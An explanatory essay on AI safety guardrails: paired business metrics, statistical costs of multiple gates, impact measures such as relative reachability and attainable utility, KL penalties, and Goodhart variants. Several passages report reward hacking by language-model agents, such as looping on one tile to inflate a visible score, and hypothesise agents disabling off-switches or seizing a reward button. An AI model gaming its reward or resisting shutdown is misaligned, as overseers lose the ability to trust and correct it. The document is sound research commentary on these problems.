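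Suppose a designer tests each method on 1,000 harmless requests, drawn at random from everything people ask a model, and rejects any method that spoils more than 3% of the answers. This test will almost certainly catch a shortcut that spoils 10% of all answers, whichever 10% it is, so the designer doesn't need to have listed Swahili, cooking or tax law as dimensions of quality. But it will almost certainly miss a shortcut that spoils one answer in a thousand. That does little harm if all requests matter about equally, but the harm could be serious if the spoiled answer would have gone to someone asking about an overdose, and a larger general test would be a poor way to look for such cases. Real benchmarks also aren't random samples of what people ask, so they can miss damage to common uses as well as rare ones.

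### Guardrails in business

Managers had similar ideas long before anyone used AI to search for safety methods. Andrew Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, advised them to pair indicators so that one measures an effect and the other its counter-effect. In an example from the notes *'High Output Management' by Andrew S. Grove* (2016), a manager who tracks inventory levels should also track shortages. A manager who watches only inventory will tend to reduce it, which is good until the company can't respond to a change in demand. In *LEADERSHIP LIBRARY*, another set of excerpts from the book, Grove recommends pairing measures of quantity with measures of quality. To choose either pairing, a manager has to predict which shortcut the first measure will encourage, but doesn't need to list everything they value.

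Online experiments offer more practical experience with guardrails. In an *A/B test*, a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Kohavi, Tang and Xu's *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on such tests, describes a change to how Microsoft's search engine Bing displayed advertisements. The change raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States. Revenue alone would be a bad objective, because a team could raise it by covering the page with advertisements. Microsoft accepted the change because the main measures of user experience did not get significantly worse.

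The same experiment set off an alarm for revenue that was too high. The gain was real in this case, but implausibly good results usually mean that something has broken, such as a system that counts every sale twice, and such an alarm can catch the fault without anyone having predicted it. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), the full textbook, divides guardrail metrics into those that protect the business and those that check the experiment itself. It recommends that every experiment include a check for *sample ratio mismatch*, which occurs when the sizes of the two groups differ from the planned split by more than chance would explain. Many faults can cause a mismatch, so this check is also a broad counterweight.

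Kohavi, Tang and Xu compare some guardrails to passenger safety on a cruise ship. No improvement in the food or lighting could justify making passengers less safe. They also recall Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, which crashed in Florida in 1972, killing 101 people. The crew was preoccupied with a burned-out indicator light and didn't notice that the autopilot was off and the plane was losing altitude, the crucial guardrail metric. An automatic gate avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on people to watch the metric.

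Airbnb, the home rental company, built a system to stop teams from improving their own metrics at other teams' expense. According to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), the system checks whether a protected metric has fallen past a threshold, whether the experiment has collected enough data, and, for especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, whether there is any statistically significant decline. It flagged about 25 experiments a month, and the company stopped about five of them after review. The other 20 may have been false alarms or losses that people judged acceptable. Airbnb's system therefore relies on people to review the flagged changes, whereas a gate in an automated search usually accepts or rejects changes without human review.

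The music service Spotify requires certain guardrails whenever several teams experiment on the same part of its app. In 2025, 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the mobile home screen alone. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* states that the company rolls back 42% of experiments after guardrail metrics detect regressions, but that this includes experiments in which the success metric merely failed to improve. The figure therefore doesn't show what share of harmful changes the guardrails catch. Airbnb's five a month doesn't show this either, because nobody knows how many harmful changes passed without a flag.

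There is little published information about how many guardrails a typical team uses, but the published numbers are small. *Guardrail metrics*, a guide from the analytics software company Mixpanel, advises starting with two or three. Dmitriev and colleagues reported that Microsoft's teams based their decisions on a handful of metrics. One reason is that someone has to decide how much loss to tolerate on each guardrail. Another is that each additional guardrail requires more data, which for these companies means more users or longer experiments.

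This experience supports short lists, but the comparison with AI is imperfect. Engineers who test a new button usually know that crashing the app is unacceptable, even if nobody measures crashes. They also propose changes one at a time, while an automated search may try far stranger ones. Even with these advantages, teams need to maintain their metrics. Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe teams that revise metrics after learning their limitations, and give the share of users who click as an example of a measure that proved too easy to game.

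### What an extra gate costs

Gates also reject good solutions by mistake, and how often depends on the kind of test. Schultzberg's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* distinguishes two. A change passes an *inferiority test* unless there is evidence of harm. It passes a *non-inferiority test* only if there is evidence that any harm is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. With very little data, almost every change passes the first and fails the second. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's gate on general abilities is an inferiority test, the more lenient kind. Spotify's teams commonly begin with inferiority tests, and almost all of them use non-inferiority tests within a year.

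Suppose each gate is an inferiority test that wrongly rejects 5% of honest solutions, and that these errors are independent across gates. Then the share of honest solutions that pass all n gates is 0.95ⁿ.

| Number of gates | Honest solutions that pass all of them | Error rate per gate that would let at least 95% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | 81% | 1.25% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 0.25% |

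With 20 gates, the designer rejects almost two thirds of the genuine solutions. If genuine solutions are rare to begin with, the search may end with nothing better than the original model, or with a degenerate solution that happens to pass all 20.

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, propose corrections for both kinds of test. For inferiority tests, they divide the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, as in the last column. This makes each gate less likely to detect real harm unless the designer collects more data. By the standard sample-size formula, each of 20 corrected gates needs about 2.2 times as much data as a single uncorrected gate to detect the same decline equally often. If every gate has its own test questions, 20 corrected gates need about seven times as many questions in total as four corrected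 gates.

Non-inferiority tests cause a bigger problem. Experimenters often plan for a *power* of 80%, which for a guardrail means that a truly harmless change has an 80% chance of passing. Such a change passes five independent guardrails only 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and ten less than 11% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore raise the power of each test to

1 − β/(G + 1),

where G is the number of guardrails and β is the acceptable chance of wrongly rejecting a good change. The extra 1 covers the requirement that at least one success metric improve. With β = 0.2 and five guardrails, each test needs a power of about 96.7%.

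One simulation modelled decisions with five success metrics, five guardrails and four further checks. When the metrics were independent, truly good changes passed only about 26% of the time without correction and 86% of the time with the full correction. When the success and guardrail metrics were almost perfectly correlated, 62% passed without correction. Correlated guardrails block fewer good changes because their errors tend to coincide, but for the same reason each one adds less protection.

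Schultzberg and colleagues also prove that the chance of letting a harmful change through needs no correction for the number of guardrails. The change has to pass every guardrail, so adding more gives it no extra chances. But the proof covers a single decision, and a search involves many. If a harmful method has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the search tries 100 such methods independently, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. Bing has a similar problem with its success metric, since its relevance team tests thousands of changes a year and some look good by accident. Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that the team gives credit for a gain only after a separate experiment has measured it again.

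The arithmetic is therefore a good reason not to add gates carelessly, but it doesn't show that four gates are always better than 20. A website can't easily recruit more users, but a laboratory with plenty of test questions can use a longer list of gates and repeat every test on the finalists.

### Whether a few scores can stand in for many

A short list of counterweights would cover more qualities if most qualities rose and fell together. In AI models, many do. Given a table of models' benchmark scores, *principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. If the first few sums capture nearly all the variation, they can roughly predict the whole table.

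Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied this method to 77 models from 21 families. Their benchmarks included general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three explained about 97%. They also cite two earlier analyses of other collections of tests. Ilić found that one factor explained 85% of performance, and Burnell and colleagues found that three factors explained 82%. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) did the same with 32 benchmarks and found that five components explained about 97%, although it could not match them to clear subjects such as reasoning or coding.

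In March 2026, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reported on 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variation, and every benchmark was strongly related to it. A designer could reasonably conclude that if nine of these benchmarks were already guardrails, the tenth would add little.

Even a factor that explains 75% of the variance leaves more variation unexplained than it seems to, because variance is measured in squared units. If scores on a typical benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points across models, the unexplained quarter of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 5 points. The results also depend on the method and on which tests are included. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that principal component analysis, when used to look for common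 factors, treats all variation as shared and makes no allowance for measurement error. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement over whether there is one factor or three partly to studies that didn't cover a broad enough range of tasks.

*DEPART* (May 2026), a study of models across languages, found that performance carried over between some kinds of test but not others. On tests of language understanding, the identity of the model accounted for two thirds of the variation, and a model that did well on one test tended to do well on another. On reasoning tests, strength in mathematics, common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to did not go together in this way. Particular models also did about 5 points better or worse in particular languages, and none of the measured features explained why. A guardrail metric measured only in English could easily miss a loss of that size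 in Swahili.

The main objection is that all these correlations come from models that nobody had optimized against the guardrails. A correlation can disappear once somebody acts on it. Kohavi, Tang and Xu give an example from Microsoft's Office 365, whose users are less likely to cancel if they see more error messages and crashes. This is because heavy users see more of both and are also the least likely to leave. Making the software crash more often wouldn't keep more customers. Similarly, general knowledge and Swahili may improve together across models because larger models trained on more text are better at both, but fine-tuning one model could damage its Swahili without affecting its general knowledge.

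Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It warned that comparing models released years apart inflates such figures, since a 2019 model will do worse than a recent one on almost any test. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for the correlations. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability drives all the scores, so developers can only improve everything together. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once.

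In Epoch AI's data, the first component captured only about half of the variation. The second, which was of borderline significance, combined high scores on multi-step computer tasks with low scores on vision and some advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest on it. Since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, Epoch AI took this as weak evidence for the contingent world. If developers can raise one ability without raising the others, an optimizer may also be able to lower one ability alone, and a guardrail on general ability would not show the loss.

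Defenders of short lists can answer that a search for safety methods breaks these correlations only if doing so raises its score, and that crude training may well damage many abilities together. That is plausible, but comparisons between finished models can't confirm it. A direct test would optimize a single model under a few guardrails and then check whether abilities outside the list had declined. Without such a test, the benchmark correlations mainly support using a few guardrails against general damage, and they give little assurance about narrow damage that raises the score.

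### Learning the next patch from the last ones

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has suggested a position between endless patching and confidence in a short list of guardrails. Armstrong accepts that the nearest unblocked strategy is a real problem. In Armstrong's example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase while rushing. Its owner forbids breaking white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and each new ban leads it to break another kind. Armstrong proposes that the robot treat the patches as examples and infer the general behaviour they are meant to prevent. After two or three vases, it might conclude that it shouldn't break any.

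Even the first patch requires some learning of this kind, since the robot has to recognize white vases in every room and every light. Armstrong hopes that a varied enough set of patches would let an agent infer restrictions very different from the examples, such as a rule against imprisoning small children. A designer would still write a short list, but the agent would extend it. Armstrong leaves open whether any set of examples would be rich enough, and whether the agent might instead learn to manipulate the person writing the patches.

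One commenter objected that the problem seemed artificial. A child scolded for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break blue ones, and the commenter argued that a system with human-level understanding should likewise grasp what a patch is for. But an agent that pursues only the score can understand a patch's purpose and still have no reason to respect it.

Another commenter was more hopeful because neural networks often generalize well, apparently by learning simple patterns. "Don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases", so a preference for simplicity would help. The reply was that this works only when the rule people want is the simpler one. If people reward an agent by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its experience will often be that reward comes from button presses. An agent that learned this would try to control the button. Guardrails against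 over-refusal could have a similar problem. If a model is corrected for refusing soup recipes, chemistry homework and crime novels, the simplest rule that fits all the corrections is to answer everything.

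## Limiting change in general instead of listing harms

### The vase nobody mentioned

Impact measures penalize change in general, with the aim of preventing harms before anyone has seen or listed them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the shortest path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward depends only on the box. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but would also need penalties for harm to the lamps, carpets and people in the room.

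An impact measure penalizes change itself. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is a *baseline*, a state of the world used for comparison. The function d measures how far the actual state has moved from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A weight works better than a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. A large reward for the omelette will outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the reward for saving a few seconds will not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

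The simplest deviation measure d counts the features that differ from the baseline. It gives the same penalty for pushing a crate across the floor as for wedging it in a corner where nobody can get it out. Another measure depends only on whether the agent could still restore the baseline. Any irreversible act then brings the maximum penalty, so a robot that has broken one vase can break 99 more without adding to the penalty.

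### A small room, worked by hand

Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, *relative reachability*, counts the options that an action destroys. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent can eventually get from state x to state y, and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.) The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all |S| possible states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

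Suppose a room has two rows of three cells. The robot starts in the top left cell, its goal is the top right cell, and a vase stands between them. The straight path takes two steps and breaks the vase, while the detour through the bottom row takes four. A state consists of the robot's position and the vase's condition. The robot can be in any of the other five cells while the vase is intact and in any of the six once it is broken, so there are 11 states.

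Before the robot breaks the vase, it can reach all 11 states. Afterwards it can reach only the six in which the vase is broken, so the deviation is 5/11, or about 0.45. The detour keeps all 11 states reachable, so its deviation is 0. If the robot loses 1 point per step and is penalized once for the broken vase, the straight path saves 2 points in steps but loses 0.45β for the deviation. The robot therefore takes the detour when β is above 4.4, without having been told that vases matter.

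The relative reachability penalty grows with the amount of damage, but each increase is smaller than the last. Krakovna and colleagues work through a case with two vases and four states, ignoring the robot's position. Breaking one vase puts half of the states out of reach, for a penalty of 1/2, and breaking both raises it to 3/4. By the same calculation, breaking k vases gives a penalty of 1 − (1/2)ᵏ, so the tenth vase adds only about 0.001, and breaking a hundred vases is penalized barely more than breaking ten.

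### How many random goals are enough

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals, which may have nothing to do with the task. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue those goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most future reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a now and then did its best on that goal, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

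penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

total reward = r(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The division expresses the penalty as a share of what the agent could achieve by waiting, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Turner and colleagues hoped that damage which hinders one goal would usually hinder many others. A broken machine in a factory, for example, makes every kind of widget harder to produce. If that hope is right, preserving the ability to pursue arbitrary goals would also preserve the ability to pursue the correct one, which nobody has managed to write down.

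They tested this with goals that assign a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. If the attainable values of different goals were unrelated, a designer would need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". The tests used 30 random goals by default, but five were enough.

In the small room, suppose a patient robot would pursue a random goal by going to the best of the 11 states and staying there. Breaking the vase puts that state out of reach if it is one of the five with an intact vase, which has a probability of 5/11. With five random goals, the chance that this happens for at least one is 1 − (6/11)⁵, or about 95%. On average, the best attainable value falls from 11/12 to 6/7, a drop of about 6.5%. With Turner and colleagues' default λ of 0.67, the penalty is about 0.04. The detour's two extra steps lower the reward by less than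 0.01, because their default discount lowers a future reward of 1 by only 0.4% per step. The robot therefore goes around the vase, even though none of its goals is about vases.

This is good evidence that a few measurements can prevent damage nobody listed. But five goals are enough here only because breaking the vase removes nearly half of the states. If an action removed one state in a thousand, the designer would need about 3,000 random goals for the same 95% chance. Random goals, like a general test of harmless requests, therefore catch broad damage far more easily than narrow damage.

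Turner and colleagues compared several designs on five gridworlds, which are simple environments made of square cells. Each gridworld contains one side effect that does not change the reward. In the table, "yes" means the agent achieved the best available outcome.

| Design | Keeps crate out of corner | Avoids hitting person | Leaves off-switch working | Doesn't put rescued vase back | Doesn't block pallet |
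|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Attainable utility, full version | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same, compared with starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Same, compared with never acting | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Same, penalizing only losses | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

Random goals account for little of the difference between the two methods. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalized gains as well as losses. The agents with "no" in the last two columns failed in ways that the unpenalized agent did not, so a badly designed impact measure can create new problems.

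### Choosing what counts as no change

One such problem is *interference*. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, in which the sushi is uneaten, the customer eating it counts as an irreversible change, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt. On a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 means the agent interferes in this way, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty and this baseline scored 0.

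Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this problem, since the customer would have eaten anyway. But it can lead to *offsetting*, where the agent undoes what it was rewarded for. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would break if left on a moving belt. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. It therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 here, and one with discounted relative reachability and this baseline scored 0.

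Both papers recommend a *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized for a change once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing it later. However, this baseline can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. The designer can detect this harm by simulating and comparing the futures that follow the action and inaction, but this requires a model of the environment.

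Limiting change in general still requires somebody to decide what doing nothing means. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Spilling coffee in the car is no loss compared with a crash, so the agent is not penalized for it. Krakovna and colleagues note that "keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but is hard to define without referring to the task. The designer may therefore still have to list which kinds of inaction are acceptable.

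An agent that expects people to shut it down can keep all its options by disabling its off-switch, so a penalty on losing options doesn't discourage this. A penalty on gaining them does, but it also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

The penalty also depends on how the world is described. If the robot's sensors don't distinguish intact vases from broken ones, breaking a vase carries no penalty. Too much detail can also weaken the penalty. Suppose a vase has one intact state and 99 broken ones, which differ only in how the pieces lie, and the robot can rearrange the pieces. Breaking the vase now removes one state in 100, so the penalty falls from 1/2 to 1/100 although the damage is the same. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value and learning those weights from human feedback. That would help, but it again requires working out what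 people value.

A designer can also choose auxiliary goals that suit the task. Turner and colleagues imagine training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and then using those skills as auxiliary goals in a more ambitious job. The designer would still have to write a list, but a list of useful abilities could be much shorter than a list of harms, because one ability, such as making widgets, depends on many things staying intact.

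The penalty's weight is harder to choose without measuring harm. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each design and kept the one that did best on a hidden measure of the designer's true preferences. A designer who can't list the harms has no such measure. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a severe penalty and easing it until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ automatically during operation and gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but the guarantee doesn't help with outcomes that nobody recognizes as undesirable.

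### Larger worlds and language-model agents

Gridworlds with a few dozen states are an easy test. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder one based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent that disturbs one pattern can set off changes across the board. *SafeLife 1.0* described side effects as a large unsolved problem and said both impact measures needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments.

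Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary goal in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Its reward ignored green patterns, and they measured side effects by how much the green patterns differed from what would have developed without the agent.

| Task | Side effects, relative to unpenalized agent | Reward, relative to unpenalized agent |
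|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 27.8% | higher |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about equal |

One measurement, defined without reference to green cells, reduced the damage on all four tasks. This supports the idea that a few measurements can help a great deal, but most of the damage remained on two of the tasks.

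The auxiliary goal was also less arbitrary than a random number for each state. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a small neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which became the goal. When Turner and colleagues used a random formula instead, side effects fell by 48% on the task with randomly appearing cells but only slightly on the others. Using four or eight goals did not improve results as they had expected based on the gridworld results. When they made the penalty strong enough, the agent stopped moving.

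They also tested a cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On two of the tasks where only the agent changed the world, it reduced side effects more than the auxiliary goal did, but the agent earned less reward. Penalizing all change works poorly in a world that changes by itself. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

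Language models have knowledge these agents lacked, such as what a box and a corner are. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the original AI Safety Gridworlds into text and tested four models on them without further training. In the side-effects task, an agent has to push a box out of its way and can easily leave it where nobody can retrieve it. The visible score doesn't penalize this, but a hidden score does.

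| Model | Visible score | Hidden score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.4 | 28.5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.2 | 34.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 42.4 | 34.1 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 32.3 | 22.8 | 9.5 |

In one batch of runs for each of three models, the gap was exactly 10 points and the two scores varied by the same amount. This would happen if the agent incurred a 10-point penalty in every run, so the average gaps suggest that harmful pushes were common.

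Çağatan and Zhao place little weight on these gaps, which are smaller than those in some of their other tasks. The models, all older than the strongest current ones, didn't reliably avoid an irreversible change by default. They might have followed a request to keep the box retrievable, but the prompt showed them only the grid, their own symbol and the four possible moves. Çağatan and Zhao did not test an impact measure. Using the stepwise baseline here would first require adding a way to do nothing, since the prompt allowed only moves.

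### What a perfect limit would achieve

Suppose these practical problems were solved and an optimizer could leave everything outside its objective unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that this would remove the danger in their model, where optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually ruins whatever the proxy omits. If the omitted attributes stay fixed, and the proxy values the others correctly given those fixed levels, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

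This kind of safety can prevent useful trades. In the earlier example with four attributes, the three measured ones began at −1 and the unmeasured one at 3, which gave a utility of about −8.2. The attributes' total couldn't exceed 0, and these values already add up to 0. With the fourth attribute fixed at 3, the optimizer can't improve the others, so utility stays at about −8.2, although lowering the fourth to make room for the others could raise it to −4.

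Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the limit with regular updates. At each update, the designer lets the optimizer trade resources between the attribute that would gain most from them and the one that would lose least by giving them up, while all the others stay fixed. In the example, the optimizer first moves resources from the attribute at 3 to one at −1, so that both reach 1. It then evens out each of these with one of the two attributes still at −1. Utility rises from −8.2 to −6.2, then −5.1, then −4, the best possible value. Measuring two attributes at a time is enough, provided that nothing else changes and the designer knows which two to pick. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that reliably keeping a large and unknown set of attributes fixed will probably remain hard.

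### Keeping a model close to the original

In model training, the original model offers a natural baseline. Developers often subtract a penalty for *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which measures how much the new model's distribution of responses differs from the original's. For a given prompt,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where the sum covers all possible responses y, π(y) is the probability that the new model gives response y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the original does. Developers average this over many prompts, multiply it by a weight β and subtract it from the score. The divergence is zero if the models behave identically, and its unit is the *nat*. Picking the best of n answers produces a divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for four answers and about 10 nats for 60,000.

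Such a penalty can rule out blanket refusal without a test of harmless requests. In the invented example at the start, the original model refused 40% of jailbreak prompts and 5% of harmless ones. To refuse everything, it must diverge by at least ln(1/0.4), or 0.9 nats, on jailbreak prompts and ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, on harmless ones. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the average is about 2 nats. The truly improved model could diverge by as little as 0.17 nats. A penalty with β above about 0.11 would therefore favour the improved model, if training found a version that changed nothing else. But a limit of 10 nats would easily allow a model that refuses everything.

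Narrow damage can incur a much smaller penalty. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is in Swahili, and the original model answers 90% of those well. A new model that never answers them well could diverge by only ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats, on each Swahili prompt. Averaged over all prompts, that is 0.0023 nats, so losing the ability to answer well in Swahili would barely increase the penalty. By contrast, if the original model chose evenly among 1,000 harmless opening sentences and the new model always uses the same one, the divergence is 6.9 nats, even though the change harms nobody. KL divergence measures how surprising the new behaviour would be from the original model, regardless of whether that behaviour harms anyone.

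*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examined how divergence relates to quality. The researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its ratings and optimized against the proxies. As divergence grew, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the penalty weight). Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. The penalty limited how far the model moved, much like stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

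Even a strict limit on divergence from the original model can fail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy as true utility plus an error. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, then some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no divergence and no more true utility than the original model.

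Suppose a model's chance of an error above t is 1/t², and 1% of a new model's responses have errors above 10,000. This adds at least 100 to the average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.13 nats. If instead 0.1% of responses have errors above 1,000,000, the score rises by at least 1,000 and the divergence falls to about 0.02 nats. With a light tail, where the chance of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, a gain of 100 would require about 100 nats. Kwa and colleagues also proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, loosening the penalty can greatly increase true utility. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, so their heavy-tail theorem is a warning about future scores and doesn't show that current KL penalties fail in this way.

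Researchers have since looked for better measures of distance. KL penalties usually compare individual actions, but a small change in actions can lead to a very different situation, as when a driver turns the wheel slightly at the wrong moment. *Correlated Proxies* therefore penalizes changes in how often the agent visits each state, measured by chi-squared divergence. In its experiments, this prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty in several environments.

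Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. In one task, an agent should complete laps of a track but can also collect rewards by stepping back and forth over one tile. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth. Their visible score reached about 22, while their hidden score ended near 0, out of a maximum of about 50. Çağatan and Zhao did not vary the penalty's weight, so a stronger one might have prevented the exploit. But the original models had scored below −20 on both measures, so keeping a model close to its original behaviour would not have taught it to complete laps.

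AI agents that search for safety methods often choose on their own to limit how much the model changes. Chen and colleagues found that 63% of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed included an anchor, either a KL penalty or ordinary instruction data mixed into the training, to keep the model near its original weights or behaviour. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced general abilities, which gave the agents a practical reason to add an anchor.

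One of the study's experiments used a KL term to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's mistaken belief, but it provides little evidence that anchoring a model to its original behavior makes safety training more effective. The experiment measured *headroom closed*, the share of the gap between a model's starting score and the best possible score that a method closes. When the agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, their best method closed 4.5%. Allowing them to add a KL term raised this to 18.7%. But this term taught the model what to change by pulling it toward a teacher, for instance a frozen copy that sees the question without the user's pressure. The experiment also covered only one model, with one run for each condition.

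An anchor made of ordinary instruction data mainly protects the behaviour that data covers. If the data includes no Swahili, a method can damage the model's Swahili without the anchor directly penalizing it. The same is true of a KL penalty computed on prompts without Swahili, so developers still have to decide which prompts represent the behaviour they want to keep.

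## Which Goodhart failures another metric can repair

The three proposals partly address different problems: an optimizer that finds a way around each new rule, crude shortcuts that a well-chosen test exposes, and a search that drifts far from the conditions in which anyone checked the score. All three are examples of Goodhart's law, but adding a guardrail metric helps much more with some than with others.

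Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants. In their basic model, a regulator has a goal but can observe only a metric, and accepts every state where the metric reaches some threshold. A *regressional* failure comes from noise in the metric. In an *extremal* failure, selection pushes the metric outside the range where it tracked the goal. In a *causal* failure, someone raises the metric without affecting whatever made it informative. In an *adversarial* failure, another agent exploits the metric for its own ends. They model a single metric but note that similar dynamics apply to multiple metrics and restrictions, so guardrail metrics can fail in the same four ways.

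### Regressional: the luckiest score wins

Suppose M equals G plus random noise that averages zero. A method with a very high score is then probably both good and lucky. If true quality and noise are normally distributed and each accounts for half of the variance in scores, a method that scores 10 points above average has an expected true quality only 5 points above average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction.

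The more methods a search tries, the more its best score tends to overstate that method's true value. If 150 methods are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the best score will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations of noise too high. With 15 methods it would be about 1.7, and with 1,500 about 3.4. The safety benchmarks in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* had about 200 test examples on average. A model that gets half of 200 examples right has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the best of 150 such models would appear about 9 points better than it is. The study ranked methods by a combination of several benchmarks, so this is only an illustration, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their winning scores are biased upwards for this reason.

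A gate on another quality barely changes this. If half of the 150 methods pass the gate, the best score among the remaining 75 will still be about 2.4 standard deviations too high. Methods can also pass gates by luck. In a run on a 72-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the lower end of its confidence interval for over-refusal was above 1.005 on a ten-point scale. The winning method passed with a lower end of 1.004.

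Another metric helps if it measures the same quality and the designer averages it into the objective. Averaging four independent, equally noisy measurements halves the noise and therefore the overstatement. A fresh test of the selected method removes the bias, because nobody chose the method for its luck on that test. But if the designer retests ten equally good finalists and reports the best result, that result will again be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using an unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods and a separate audit to measure the one they chose.

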